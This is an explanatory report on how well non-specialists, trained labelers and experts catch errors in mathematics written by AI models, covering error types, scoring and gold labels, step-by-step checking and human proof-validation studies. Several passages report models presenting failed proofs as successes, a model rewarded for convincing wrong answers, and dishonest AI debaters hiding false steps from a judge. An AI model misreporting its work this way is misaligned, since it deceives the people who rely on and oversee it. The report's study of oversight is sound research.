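# How well people of different skill levels check mathematics written by AI models

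## What it means to check a model's mathematics

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write mathematics at every level from school exercises to research papers, mostly in ordinary sentences and formulas. Someone then has to decide whether it is correct. A teacher looks over a worked answer before giving it to a class, an AI company pays workers to mark a model's mistakes so that the next model makes fewer, and a journal sends a manuscript to referees. Software can check a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every inference, but a person still has to check a proof written in ordinary prose. Researchers have tried to measure how many errors readers find, and whether they find more when they judge an argument piece by piece.

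In this report, a *solution* is a worked answer to a problem, ending in a value that anyone can check on its own. A *proof* is an argument meant to show that a statement is true, and it has no final value that would reveal an error.

### One wrong solution

Each tree that Bart fells gives him 75 logs of firewood. His fire takes 5 logs a day, and he keeps it going from the start of November until the end of February, in a year that is not a leap year. How many trees must he fell? November has 30 days, December and January have 31 each, and February has 28, for a total of 120 days. Bart burns 600 logs in that time, so he needs 600 ÷ 75 = 8 trees.

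Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, print a different solution to this problem. It comes from a model that they had rewarded for wrong answers that look convincing. Cut into five steps, it runs like this:

| Step | What the model wrote | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need the number of days from November 1 through February 28 | Yes |
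| 2 | November has 11 days and February has 28 | No, November has 30 |
| 3 | 28 − 11 = 14 days | No, the difference is 17, and subtracting makes no sense here anyway |
| 4 | 14 × 5 = 70 logs | The multiplication is right, but the 14 is not |
| 5 | 70 / 75 = 16.67, which rounds to 17 trees | No, 70 / 75 is about 0.93 |

A *whole-solution judgment* is one verdict on the entire argument. The correct verdict on the firewood solution is "wrong", and readers get full marks for it however they reach it. One reader knows how many days November has. Another skips the dates but rejects the division because 70 is smaller than 75. A third works out that the answer is 8 trees, sees 17 at the bottom and reads nothing in between.

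In a *stepwise judgment*, the reader gives a separate verdict on each step or identifies the first wrong one. The correct label for the firewood solution is "step 2". This label also implies that step 1 is correct, and a reader who noticed only the division and answered "step 5" would be marked wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind the PRM800K collection of step labels, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had most of their labelers stop at the first wrong step. They argued that without an easily checked final answer, judging whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake anyway.

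A label that marks the first wrong step records nothing about the steps after it. If the 11 in the firewood solution were replaced with 30, the solution would still leave out December and January, and its division would still be wrong.

### Right answers, wrong reasons

Suppose the model had written that November has 31 days and December has 30. The two mistakes cancel, so the total is still 120 days and the answer 8 trees, and someone checking only against an answer key would accept the solution. A model can also reach a right answer by guessing it or by remembering it from its training data. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a more obvious example, in which a solution gets x = −827 from a wrong equation, then gives the correct value, x = 73, on the next line without deriving it.

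Solutions with a correct final answer contain false steps often enough to matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three models that were at the frontier when the work began. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step, or about 16%. The share seems to grow with difficulty. In *ProcessBench* (2024), which used older models, it rose from 3.5% on the easiest of four problem sets to 51.8% on the hardest. The most extreme figures come from olympiad problems and are now out of date. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found that five models from early 2025 gave the right final answer between 31% and 63% of the time. For three of them, none of the right answers came with a fully correct solution. For the best model, 14.3% did.

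A reader can't check a proof by comparing its last line with an answer key, because the problem already states the conclusion, and sound and flawed proofs both end with it.

Proofs also make the first-wrong-step label harder to interpret. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's attempt to prove that, among smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the smallest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. The proof fails at step 9, because the model has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle but not that a shortest curve exists. A first-wrong-step label would mark step 5, the harmless error. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts record *recoverable* errors, which a small correction fixes, separately from the first *fatal* error, which breaks the argument as a whole.

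### Kinds of error

Calculation errors are the ones most people think of, and the easiest to check, because the reader can redo the sum. In worked solutions, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 135 errors of arithmetic and algebra, against 230 of logic and 185 of understanding the problem. Calculation errors are very rare in proofs by strong models. Kong and colleagues sorted 94 proofs by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, that a grading model trained on expert labels had marked as failed. The proofs were for university and doctoral-exam problems, and only one failed because of a computation.

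In 14 of those 94 the model had misread the problem, and in another 27 it had taken the wrong approach from the start, for instance by trying to refute a true statement. A misreading can be tiny. One model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M, which excluded all the negative numbers. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working on research problems strengthened an assumption without saying so, or proved a special case and presented it as the full theorem. Every line of such a proof may be true, in which case a checker who reads only the steps, without comparing them with the original problem, will pass it.

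An unjustified claim is a step that may well be true but that the proof does not support. "Clearly" and "it follows that" are the usual signs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that flawed logic of this sort was the most common fault. It also found that the models almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants tend to know when they have failed. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), but the same fault has appeared on harder material. In *First Proof Second Batch*, by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), expert referees graded AI proofs of unpublished research results. They repeatedly complained that the proofs worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but relied on "standard arguments" for the hardest step. This is a problem for readers because the detail builds trust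 in the routine parts, where trust matters least.

Missing cases are difficult in a different way because there is no false sentence to find. The firewood solution leaves out December and January. Mahdavi and colleagues give an olympiad example that asks for all functions satisfying f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tries f(x) = kx, checks that it works and stops. The answer is right, but the problem also requires a proof that no other function works.

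A proof can also contain a false citation, which means it relies on a published theorem that does not exist or does not support the step it is cited for. An and colleagues found such faults in a high percentage of the references that Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 supplied in research-level proofs when there was no dedicated citation check. The logic around the reference can be flawless, so only a reader who opens the cited paper, or knows the field well enough to be suspicious, will notice the fault.

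### Who does the checking

A *non-specialist* knows school mathematics and has no training in checking. A *trained labeler* is a paid worker, usually not a research mathematician, whom a company has screened and instructed to judge model outputs. An *expert* has graduate or competition training at the level of the material, and a *domain expert* works in its exact field. Mahdavi and colleagues used seven experts, each of whom was a former national olympiad medalist or had, or was working towards, a relevant doctorate. Abouzaid and colleagues sought domain experts by asking each problem's author to suggest referees from the field.

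The labels describe a person's skill relative to a particular text. Any adult can check the firewood problem in a few minutes, while a professor of number theory may be close to a non-specialist when checking a proof about stochastic differential equations. Working conditions also affect which errors people catch. The contractors whom Kirchner and colleagues hired had 45 seconds per solution and no scratch paper, so they may have missed an error for lack of time.

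Most studies recruit one group and give it one kind of material. The olympiad graders and the research referees checked different models' work on different problems, so their results don't show which group checks better.

### Scoring a checker

Take 100 solutions, 20 of them flawed. A reader catches 60% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| | Reader rejects | Reader accepts | Total |
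|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *catch rate*, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of flawed solutions that the reader rejects, here 12 out of 20. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound solutions that the reader rejects, here 8 out of 80. The reader gives the right verdict on 12 + 72 = 84 of the 100 solutions, so the accuracy is 84%. This is only 4 percentage points more than a person would score by accepting every solution without reading it.

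People who use the checked solutions rely on the 80 that the reader accepted. Eight of those, or 10%, are flawed, compared with 20% before the check. This share also depends on how many solutions were flawed to begin with. If 50 of the 100 had been flawed, the same reader would have accepted 65, and 20 of those, or 31%, would have been wrong. A mediocre checker can therefore look good when the model makes few mistakes.

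One remedy is balanced accuracy, which Yeadon and colleagues use. It averages the catch rate with the share of sound solutions that the reader accepts. The reader here scores (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%, whatever the mix of sound and flawed solutions, and a reader who accepts everything scores 50%. Kong and colleagues treat a valid proof as the "positive" case, so the true negative rate in their paper is the catch rate.

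Often no trustworthy verdict is available to score a reader against, and researchers compare readers with one another instead. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often two checkers give the same verdict. Suppose two readers each reject 20 of the 100 solutions, and 12 of these are the same. They both accept 72, so they agree on 84%. But two people who each rejected 20 solutions at random would both reject 4% and both accept 64%, and would agree 68% of the time by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

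kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Neither percent agreement nor kappa measures accuracy. If 20 of 100 solutions are flawed, two readers who dislike the same unfamiliar notation could reject the same 10 sound solutions because of it and accept the other 90, including all 20 flawed ones. Their agreement would be 100% and their kappa would be 1.

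Agreement also depends heavily on what annotators are asked. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators judged the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first wrong one. Allowing a difference of one step raised that to 64%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Still, people who check solutions step by step may agree that a solution contains an error but disagree about where it is.

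### Gold labels

The *gold label* is the verdict that researchers treat as correct when they score a checker. People set it, usually the researchers or a panel of experts, so it can be wrong. For instance, Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' markings at least 75% of the time on a screening test. That test measures competence only to the extent that the researchers' markings were correct.

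Even grade-school problems can have faulty answer keys. Kirchner and colleagues built their experiment on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 300 of its questions in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found 26 badly posed and one with a wrong answer. In one of the badly posed questions, ten stalls of cows become twenty halfway through. *KisMATH* (2025) reports a lower rate, 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in 1,000, but it checked only questions where a single model disagreed with the key, while Vendrow and colleagues checked those where any of several models did. Answer keys are worse on harder material. Of 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

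Errors in the gold labels distort a good reader's score most. Suppose 24 of 100 solutions are flawed, but the researchers find only 20 of them. A perfect reader rejects all 24, and the four that the researchers missed count as false alarms. The reader's false-alarm rate is then 5%, or 4 of the 80 solutions labeled correct.

Some of the disagreement is over the rules for marking errors. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators not to mark a plausible claim as false just because its justification was incomplete. Kong and colleagues told theirs to accept a claim only if it was sufficiently justified, and their benchmark counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors, even recoverable ones. The same text could therefore count as sound in one study and flawed in the other, and the same reader, checking in the same way, would then have a different catch rate in each.

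Expertise reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal reviewers passed eleven research preprints in which outside experts later confirmed mistakes, though the main conclusions survived. The hardest labels can also depend on one person's judgment. Of the 24 physics solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, the study's lead author personally settled the labels for 16, after weighing physicists' annotations, where they existed, against the output of a debate between two AI models.

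## Why checking step by step might help a weaker reader, and where it fails

A reader who cannot judge a ten-page proof may still be able to tell whether line 14 follows from lines 12 and 13. Judging one line usually takes less knowledge than judging the whole argument, and the reader has to keep only a few facts in mind. The general idea is called factored cognition, in which people split a piece of reasoning into many small tasks that hardly depend on one another. The term comes from *Factored Cognition*, an outline of work by the research organisation Ought. In an experiment by Ought (2020) on arguments about movie reviews, judges who each saw a single step separated some true claims from false ones, and did better than a baseline that was no better than guessing.

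Asking for a verdict on each step also makes it harder to skim. Lightman and colleagues remark that when a solution has no easily checked answer, judging it amounts to finding its first mistake. If so, a careful reader who gives one verdict on the whole solution has already gone through every line, and asking for separate verdicts changes little. It should matter more for a reader who would otherwise check the opening, glance at the answer and trust the middle.

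A reader who rejects a particular step also shows others where to check for an error. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an overview of theoretical work on AI systems that argue before a human judge, extends this idea. One AI writes out every step of a computation, an opposing AI points to a step it considers wrong, and the human judges only that step. If a human can judge any of the steps, and the opposing AI can find a false one whenever it exists, a single human verdict settles the whole computation, and the weaker reader doesn't have to search for the flaw.

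### How small mistakes add up

A reader who rejects a solution whenever any step looks wrong has many chances to reject a sound one. Suppose the reader wrongly rejects each correct step with probability f, and mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of accepting all n steps of a sound solution is (1 − f)^n, so the false alarm rate for the whole solution is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 20 steps and f = 2%, this is 1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33. A reader who accepts 98% of the correct steps still rejects about a third of the correct solutions.

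If three readers judge each step independently and the majority decides, a correct step fails only if at least two readers make a mistake. This happens with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³, or about 0.12%. Over 20 steps, the false alarm rate falls to about 2%. Voting also helps catch flawed steps. If each reader catches a flawed step 80% of the time, at least two of the three catch it with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, or about 90%. However, this takes 60 verdicts per solution instead of the 20 needed with one reader.

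| Steps in a sound solution | Rejected by one reader | Rejected by a vote of three on each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 33% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 87% | 11% |

The 2% and the 80% are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic, and real readers may be better or worse.

False alarms can also make a reader seem better at catching errors than they are. Suppose a 20-step solution has one flawed step, which a single reader has an 80% chance of catching. The reader rejects the solution about 86% of the time, because in about 6% of cases they miss the flaw but object to one of the 19 correct steps. A study that records only "accept" or "reject" will count these rejections as catches.

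Lightman and colleagues used their step labels to train a reward model, which scores new solutions. They likewise defined a solution's score as the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so twenty steps rated at 98% each give a score of only 67%.

### When readers miss the same things

Voting works this well only if readers make their mistakes independently. Suppose 20% of flawed steps fool every reader and the rest fool none. Each reader then catches 80% of flawed steps, and voting doesn't improve on that. Likewise, if the same unfamiliar notation causes all three readers to reject the same correct steps, the false alarm rate for a 20-step solution stays at 33%.

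Even a partial overlap in the errors readers miss can remove almost all the gain from voting. Suppose three quarters of flawed steps are easy and each reader catches 95% of them, while the rest are hard and each reader catches 35%, so that a single reader still catches 80% on average. A vote of three catches about 99% of the easy ones but only 28% of the hard ones, or about 81% overall. The vote does worse than a single reader on the hard steps because most readers are wrong about them. This is a particular problem for weak readers, who are more likely to fall below 50% on the errors that a stronger reader would be there to catch.

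Some evidence on how far errors cluster comes from machines doing a task rather than people checking one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model vote on every move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. With 20 disks it takes over a million moves, and the system made no mistakes. But if errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more of these double errors, though discarding overlong and badly formatted answers removed some of them. One move took 18 rounds of voting. They had also given the model the strategy and fixed in advance what counted as a step, advantages that a reader of a proof seldom has.

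Readers may also miss errors in model-written mathematics because they differ from human errors. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, the mathematician Terence Tao described flawed AI proofs that look perfect on the surface. He said the errors are subtle but "really stupid" once noticed, and that no human would have made them. Readers who learned from human mistakes where to be suspicious might all look in the wrong places, in which case adding a third reader with the same training would do little good.

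### True lines, false conclusion

Even readers who never misjudge a step can accept a false proof. Here is an argument that n² + 2 is divisible by 3 for every integer n:

1. If n = 3k + 1, then n² + 2 = 9k² + 6k + 3 = 3(3k² + 2k + 1).
2. If n = 3k + 2, then n² + 2 = 9k² + 12k + 6 = 3(3k² + 4k + 2).
3. In both cases, n² + 2 is a multiple of 3.

All three lines are true, but the claim is false, since n = 3 gives 11. The proof leaves out the multiples of 3, so a reader who checks it line by line finds nothing to reject. Trying a few small numbers would show that this claim is false, but that is rarely possible with a research theorem.

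Suppose the writer has to add a line that the proof had assumed without stating, "Every integer has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2." A non-specialist can then refute that line by thinking of the number 3. Finding this false step takes much less skill than noticing that a case was missing, but somebody still has to know that the line is needed.

Definitions can also shift between steps. For example, someone might argue as follows that the divisors of 30 add up to 36. The divisors of 6 add up to 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The divisors of 5 add up to 6, because 1 + 5 = 6. When two numbers have no common factor other than 1, the divisor sum of their product is the product of their divisor sums, so the answer is 6 × 6. Each line is correct under some ordinary meaning of "divisor", but the first leaves out the number itself, the second includes it, and the multiplication rule holds only if every number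 counts as a divisor of itself. The divisors of 30 actually add up to 72, or to 42 without 30 itself. A reader who saw all the lines together would have a fair chance of noticing the switch, but three readers who each saw only one line would have almost none.

A circular argument can also pass a line-by-line check. Suppose a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° starts from the fact that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two interior angles opposite it. The exterior angle and the interior angle next to it form a straight line, so the three interior angles add up to 180°. Every line is true, and the conclusion follows. But many textbooks derive the fact about exterior angles from the angle sum, and if the writer is relying on such a derivation, the proof assumes its own conclusion. To catch this, the reader has to ask how the starting fact was proved.

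Step-by-step checking also fails to catch a proof of the wrong statement, like the one that replaced |x| > M with x > M, unless one of the steps is to compare that statement with the original problem.

### Steps that stay hard

Splitting an argument into steps makes each piece shorter, but not necessarily easier to check. In 1970 Noel Baker published a proof about functions of a complex variable. One step was the claim that if two regions without holes do not overlap, then for at least one of them, the points that the function sends into that region form a set in separate pieces. The function e^z + z is a counterexample. Lasse Rempe-Gillen pointed this out about half a century later, as Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues recount in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022). By then, other mathematicians had relied on the theorem, and some had adapted the faulty method for their own proofs.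 Specialists had accepted the false step even though it fits in one sentence, which is how a step-by-step display would present it.

Hard steps can be broken into smaller ones, but each added step is another chance to reject a correct solution by mistake. If 20 steps become 100 and a reader still wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, the share of correct solutions rejected rises from 33% to 87%. To keep it at 33%, the reader would have to wrongly reject only 0.4% of correct steps. Smaller steps therefore help only if they are much easier to judge.

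Whoever divides an argument into steps also decides which claims the reader sees. In Lightman and colleagues' study, the model divided its own arguments, because it had been trained to put each step on a new line. If a model skips from one formula to another, the reader has to reconstruct the reasoning in between to judge the second formula. A model can also spend nine lines on routine algebra and one on the key step, and a form with one verdict per line gives all ten equal weight.

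Checking step by step gets harder if the writer wants the argument to pass. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before a human judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that depended on a few false steps, which neither debater could locate. Almost any step the judge checked was correct, as in an honest argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and a reader has time to check 50 chosen at random, the reader has a 5% chance of even looking at the false one.

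Checking step by step can fail even when the writer is honest. Barnes and Christiano note that experts have good reason to be confident far more often than they can write those reasons as steps a layperson could verify, because some of the reasons come from experience with many similar cases. The theoretical scheme in which a human rules on one disputed step has the same weakness. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short when written in steps an AI can judge but far too long to write out in steps a human can judge.

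### Lamport's structured proofs

In *How to Write a Proof* (1993, printed in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed replacing the running prose of a proof with a hierarchy, so that gaps would show. The top level is a short list of numbered statements. Each has its own proof, which is either a brief justification or another numbered list, and each justification names the earlier statements it uses. Readers go through the top level first and open a lower level only where they have doubts. Lamport's rule is to add levels until the lowest statements are obvious, and then add one more.

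Every list of steps ends with one marked "Q.E.D.", where the author has to explain why the preceding steps establish the goal. In a proof by cases, this includes showing that there are no other cases. The author of the argument about n² + 2 could not stop after the third line without first writing down the false claim about the forms an integer can take. Naming the earlier steps also lets a reader see circular reasoning within the proof, though a reader can still miss circular reasoning that depends on an outside theorem.

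In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) applies the method to a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus* that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak begins by choosing two points a < b in the interval, but the book's definition allows an interval to be a single point, in which case no such pair exists. He also doesn't explain why a result about a and b proves the theorem. Lamport's first step fixes both problems by stating that it suffices to *assume* that a and b are in the interval with a < b, and to prove f(b) > f(a). A mathematician fills this in without noticing, but a beginner who checked Spivak's version literally, line by line, would reject its first sentence and so raise a false alarm on a sound proof.

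Lamport's evidence that the method catches errors is his own experience. Years after finding a mistake in a well-known textbook's half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, he reread the proof repeatedly and could no longer see anything wrong with it. He began rewriting it as a structured proof and found the error within minutes. When he and Martín Abadi restructured the conventional proofs for a joint paper, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true. An expert was writing the structured proof each time, so these cases don't show whether a weaker reader would find the error in a structured proof that someone else had written. Even a mathematician who used the method himself to look for the textbook error missed it at first, and found it only when typing up the proof for Lamport to read.

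Lamport had also argued that as many as a third of published papers contain serious mistakes. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he traced that figure to the reviews of one algebraist, George Bergman. Of Bergman's 84 reviews, 28 reported an error in a proof or a result, but only 11 reported a result that was wrong.

Most mathematicians have not adopted Lamport's structured proofs. They objected that the proofs were too complicated, that they didn't explain why a theorem was true, and that a proof should be good literature. Lamport answered the first objection by saying that the extra length comes from details any rigorous proof needs, and that the hierarchy lets readers skip them. He dismissed the last as nonsense. A referee of one of his papers called the proofs very tedious and complained that they did not separate routine manipulations from surprising ideas. Another referee found the hierarchy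 very helpful when read from the top down. Lamport himself says that skeptical readers who look for errors like the format, and that people who want to skim like it less. He was still arguing for it at a 2017 talk in Heidelberg, and The Aperiodical (2017) reported that the mathematician Michael Atiyah was not convinced.

The complaint about explanation matters most for checking. Efim Zelmanov, a contributor to the collection by Bayer and colleagues, says the purpose of a proof is understanding. If a computer approved a proof in which he saw no big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives a practical reason to care about big ideas. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long argument, but someone can probably repair the mistake if the proof has a clear strategy for its main difficulties. A reader who stops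 at the first wrong step will judge such a proof the same way as one that can't be repaired.

Readers of a whole proof can also see when a claim has more than one source of support, which someone who sees only one line can't. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, start from a worry they trace to David Hume, that if each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a chain of more than 700 steps probably contains an error. They argue that real proofs are networks, in which several routes may lead to the same claim. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a single chain of 20 steps fails 18% of the time, while two independent routes of 10 steps each, either of which would be enough to prove the claim, both fail less than 1% of the time.

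But the connections between claims that justify confidence in a proof can also make readers too confident. Viteri and DeDeo observe that people also reason backwards, from a conclusion they find convincing to the claims that support it. They cite long-standing gaps in proofs of Euler's formula for polyhedra as a result of this habit. A reader who is shown a single step, without being told what it is for, has less reason to assume it is correct.

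## How students, teaching assistants and mathematicians judge proofs written by people

For more than twenty years, researchers in mathematics education have shown short arguments to students and mathematicians and asked whether the arguments are valid proofs. Several of these studies reused the same few arguments, so readers with very different training can be compared on identical text.

Most of the arguments try to prove that if the square of a positive integer n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3 too. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, took four attempts from the take-home tests of students who were learning to write proofs:

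- The *odd-and-even argument* treats odd and even squares separately, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3. It uses n for two different numbers in one equation and never justifies its conclusion.
- The *converse argument* assumes near the start that n is a multiple of 3, and shows at best that n² is one.
- The *gap argument* writes n · n = 3x and concludes in the next line that 3 divides n, without giving a reason.
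- The *sound proof* supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and shows by squaring that n² is not a multiple of 3 in either case.

### Eight students and their instructor

Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates who were about a month into a course on writing proofs. All had taken calculus, so they knew more mathematics than a non-specialist. Each student thought aloud while reading the four arguments in an interview of about an hour. After a first reading, 46% of their verdicts were right, 25% were wrong and 28% were "unsure". By the end of the interview, 81% were right. Correct verdicts on the three flawed arguments rose from 10 out of 24 to 18 out of 24, and nobody ended up rejecting the sound proof.

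Besides rereading, the students probably improved partly because of the interviewer, who was also their instructor and asked questions that sent them back to the text. Selden and Selden give these conversations most of the credit. One student who had accepted the converse argument explained it to the interviewer, tried to rewrite a line, fell silent for half a minute and then rejected the argument. The interviewer also stopped accepting "unsure" at the end. The nine "unsure" answers disappeared, while wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six.

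The students said they checked proofs step by step, but they mostly noticed faulty notation and algebra. Many of them struggled with a line of the odd-and-even argument that contains four mistakes, none of which affects whether the argument works. They also relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One student accepted the converse argument and wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand. Only two students recognized that this argument proved the converse instead of the theorem, the same two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview.

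### The same arguments, read by mathematicians

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave these four arguments to eight research mathematicians, none of them a number theorist. He then showed them up to four harder arguments, presented as journal submissions. One of these, the *primes argument*, was an invalid proof that Weber had written himself. It is supposed to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, but it relies on the false statement that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3.

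*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tested both groups under the same conditions. Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University as they read all five arguments and a sixth about logarithms. The table shows how many readers rejected each argument. The first two columns of numbers come from Selden and Selden's interviews, the third from Weber's, and the last two from Inglis and Alcock's experiment.

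| Argument | 8 students, first reading | The same 8, end of interview | 8 mathematicians | 18 students | 12 mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-and-even (flawed) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Converse (flawed) | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Primes (flawed) | not shown | not shown | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Gap (disputed) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Sound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Logarithm (disputed) | not shown | not shown | not shown | 7 | 6 |

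In Inglis and Alcock's study, mathematicians rejected the three clearly flawed arguments in all 36 of their judgments. Students rejected them in 26 of 54 (48%). They also rejected the sound proof 39% of the time, so they hardly distinguished good proofs from bad ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they spent reading.

The mathematicians caught flawed proofs far more often than the students did, but they rejected the sound proof about as often, five times out of twelve. The experiment included only one sound proof, so it gives little evidence about whether training reduces false alarms.

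The students rejected the gap argument more often than the mathematicians did (78% compared with 58%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The argument omits a standard theorem, that a prime number which divides a product must divide one of the factors. Knowing more might make a reader more lenient, because a mathematician easily fills in the theorem, while a student who doesn't know it sees an unjustified conclusion.

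Counting rejections can also make weak readers look more skilled than they are. Weber recounts an earlier study in which he and Lara Alcock had thirteen undergraduates judge a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. Weber also cites Eric Knuth's interviews with sixteen highly qualified high school teachers, many of whom were prepared to accept flawed arguments.

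### Reading between the lines

Most lines in a proof follow from earlier ones for an unstated reason, which researchers call a *warrant*. To check such a line, the reader has to notice that it needs a warrant, work out which one the writer had in mind, and decide whether it holds.

The eye movements suggest that mathematicians put more effort than students into working out how the lines of a proof connect. They looked from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines. Both groups spent similar amounts of time on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. Formulas therefore took up 45% of the mathematicians' reading time, compared with 55% of the students'.

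Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of the primes argument looked from a line back to the previous one and then returned, which might be a sign of searching for the warrant. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at the transitions that needed a warrant than at those that didn't, and students did it 5.0 more times. Six of the eight transitions needed a warrant, so part of the gap between the groups may only reflect that mathematicians looked back more often in general.

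A step-by-step checking form that shows one line at a time hides the neighboring line that mathematicians keep returning to. If the writer states the warrant, as Lamport's structured proofs require, the reader only has to judge it. Inglis and Alcock suggest stating warrants in proofs for students, or training students to look for them, but warn that too much detail could leave readers with nothing to work out and distract the stronger ones.

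Weber's interviews show what mathematicians do when they aren't sure about a line. Between them, his eight participants read 225 statements that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. For the other 77, they had to persuade themselves:

| How they came to accept the statement | Times |
|---|---|
| Wrote or spoke a small proof of it | 15 |
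| Gave an informal argument from known properties | 33 |
| Tried examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

In two cases, a single example convinced the person checking the proof. One mathematician accepted that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a after calculating that 3² + 1 is 10. The claim is true, but the method is risky. The false statement in the primes argument holds for 5, 13 and 17, so someone who tried only those numbers would have accepted it.

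Mathematicians seem to avoid this by choosing their examples well. To test whether every positive integer is a power of 2 times an odd number, one of Weber's participants tried powers of 2, then odd numbers, and then an even number that was not a power of 2. Choosing examples this way takes familiarity with the subject. An analyst told Weber that in his own field he had "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and could trust his intuition, but that in number theory he had to check every step. Another mathematician said he would probably just believe a printed proof in an unfamiliar field.

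Experts do not always describe their own reading accurately. Several of Weber's participants said they read through a proof for an overview before checking the details. But Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, far too late for a quick first pass. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, a later eye-movement study, found no skimming of research papers either. Seven of Weber's eight participants did identify the type of proof, such as a proof by contradiction, and check that its assumptions were suitable before judging individual lines. Perhaps they could usually do this from the opening lines, without skimming the whole proof.

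People may read a proof in much the same way whether they are asked to check it or to understand it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to understand one proof and to judge whether another was valid. Their eye movements were almost the same in both tasks.

### When experts disagree

Two mathematicians may disagree about a proof because one missed an error or because they have different standards. The gap argument is a clear case of different standards. All eight of Weber's participants knew the missing theorem, but they weren't sure whether a student in a beginners' course was allowed to use it. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said the answer depended on whether the student had seen the theorem. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), mathematicians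 who graded six arguments from introductory courses likewise said that their verdicts depended on the goals of the course, the instructor's expectations and the type of assessment.

Some of the objections to the sound proof were about style. One of Weber's participants rejected it because its first three lines were awkward, and one of Inglis and Alcock's complained that its ingredients were in the wrong order. The proof also has a small gap. It takes 3k to be positive, so 3k + 1 is at least 4, and the numbers 1 and 2 are never covered. This is easy to repair, and Selden and Selden's line-by-line analysis doesn't mention it. But under Kong and colleagues' rule that a correct proof has no errors, even recoverable ones, the gold label would be "flawed", and the five mathematicians who rejected the proof would have given the right verdict.

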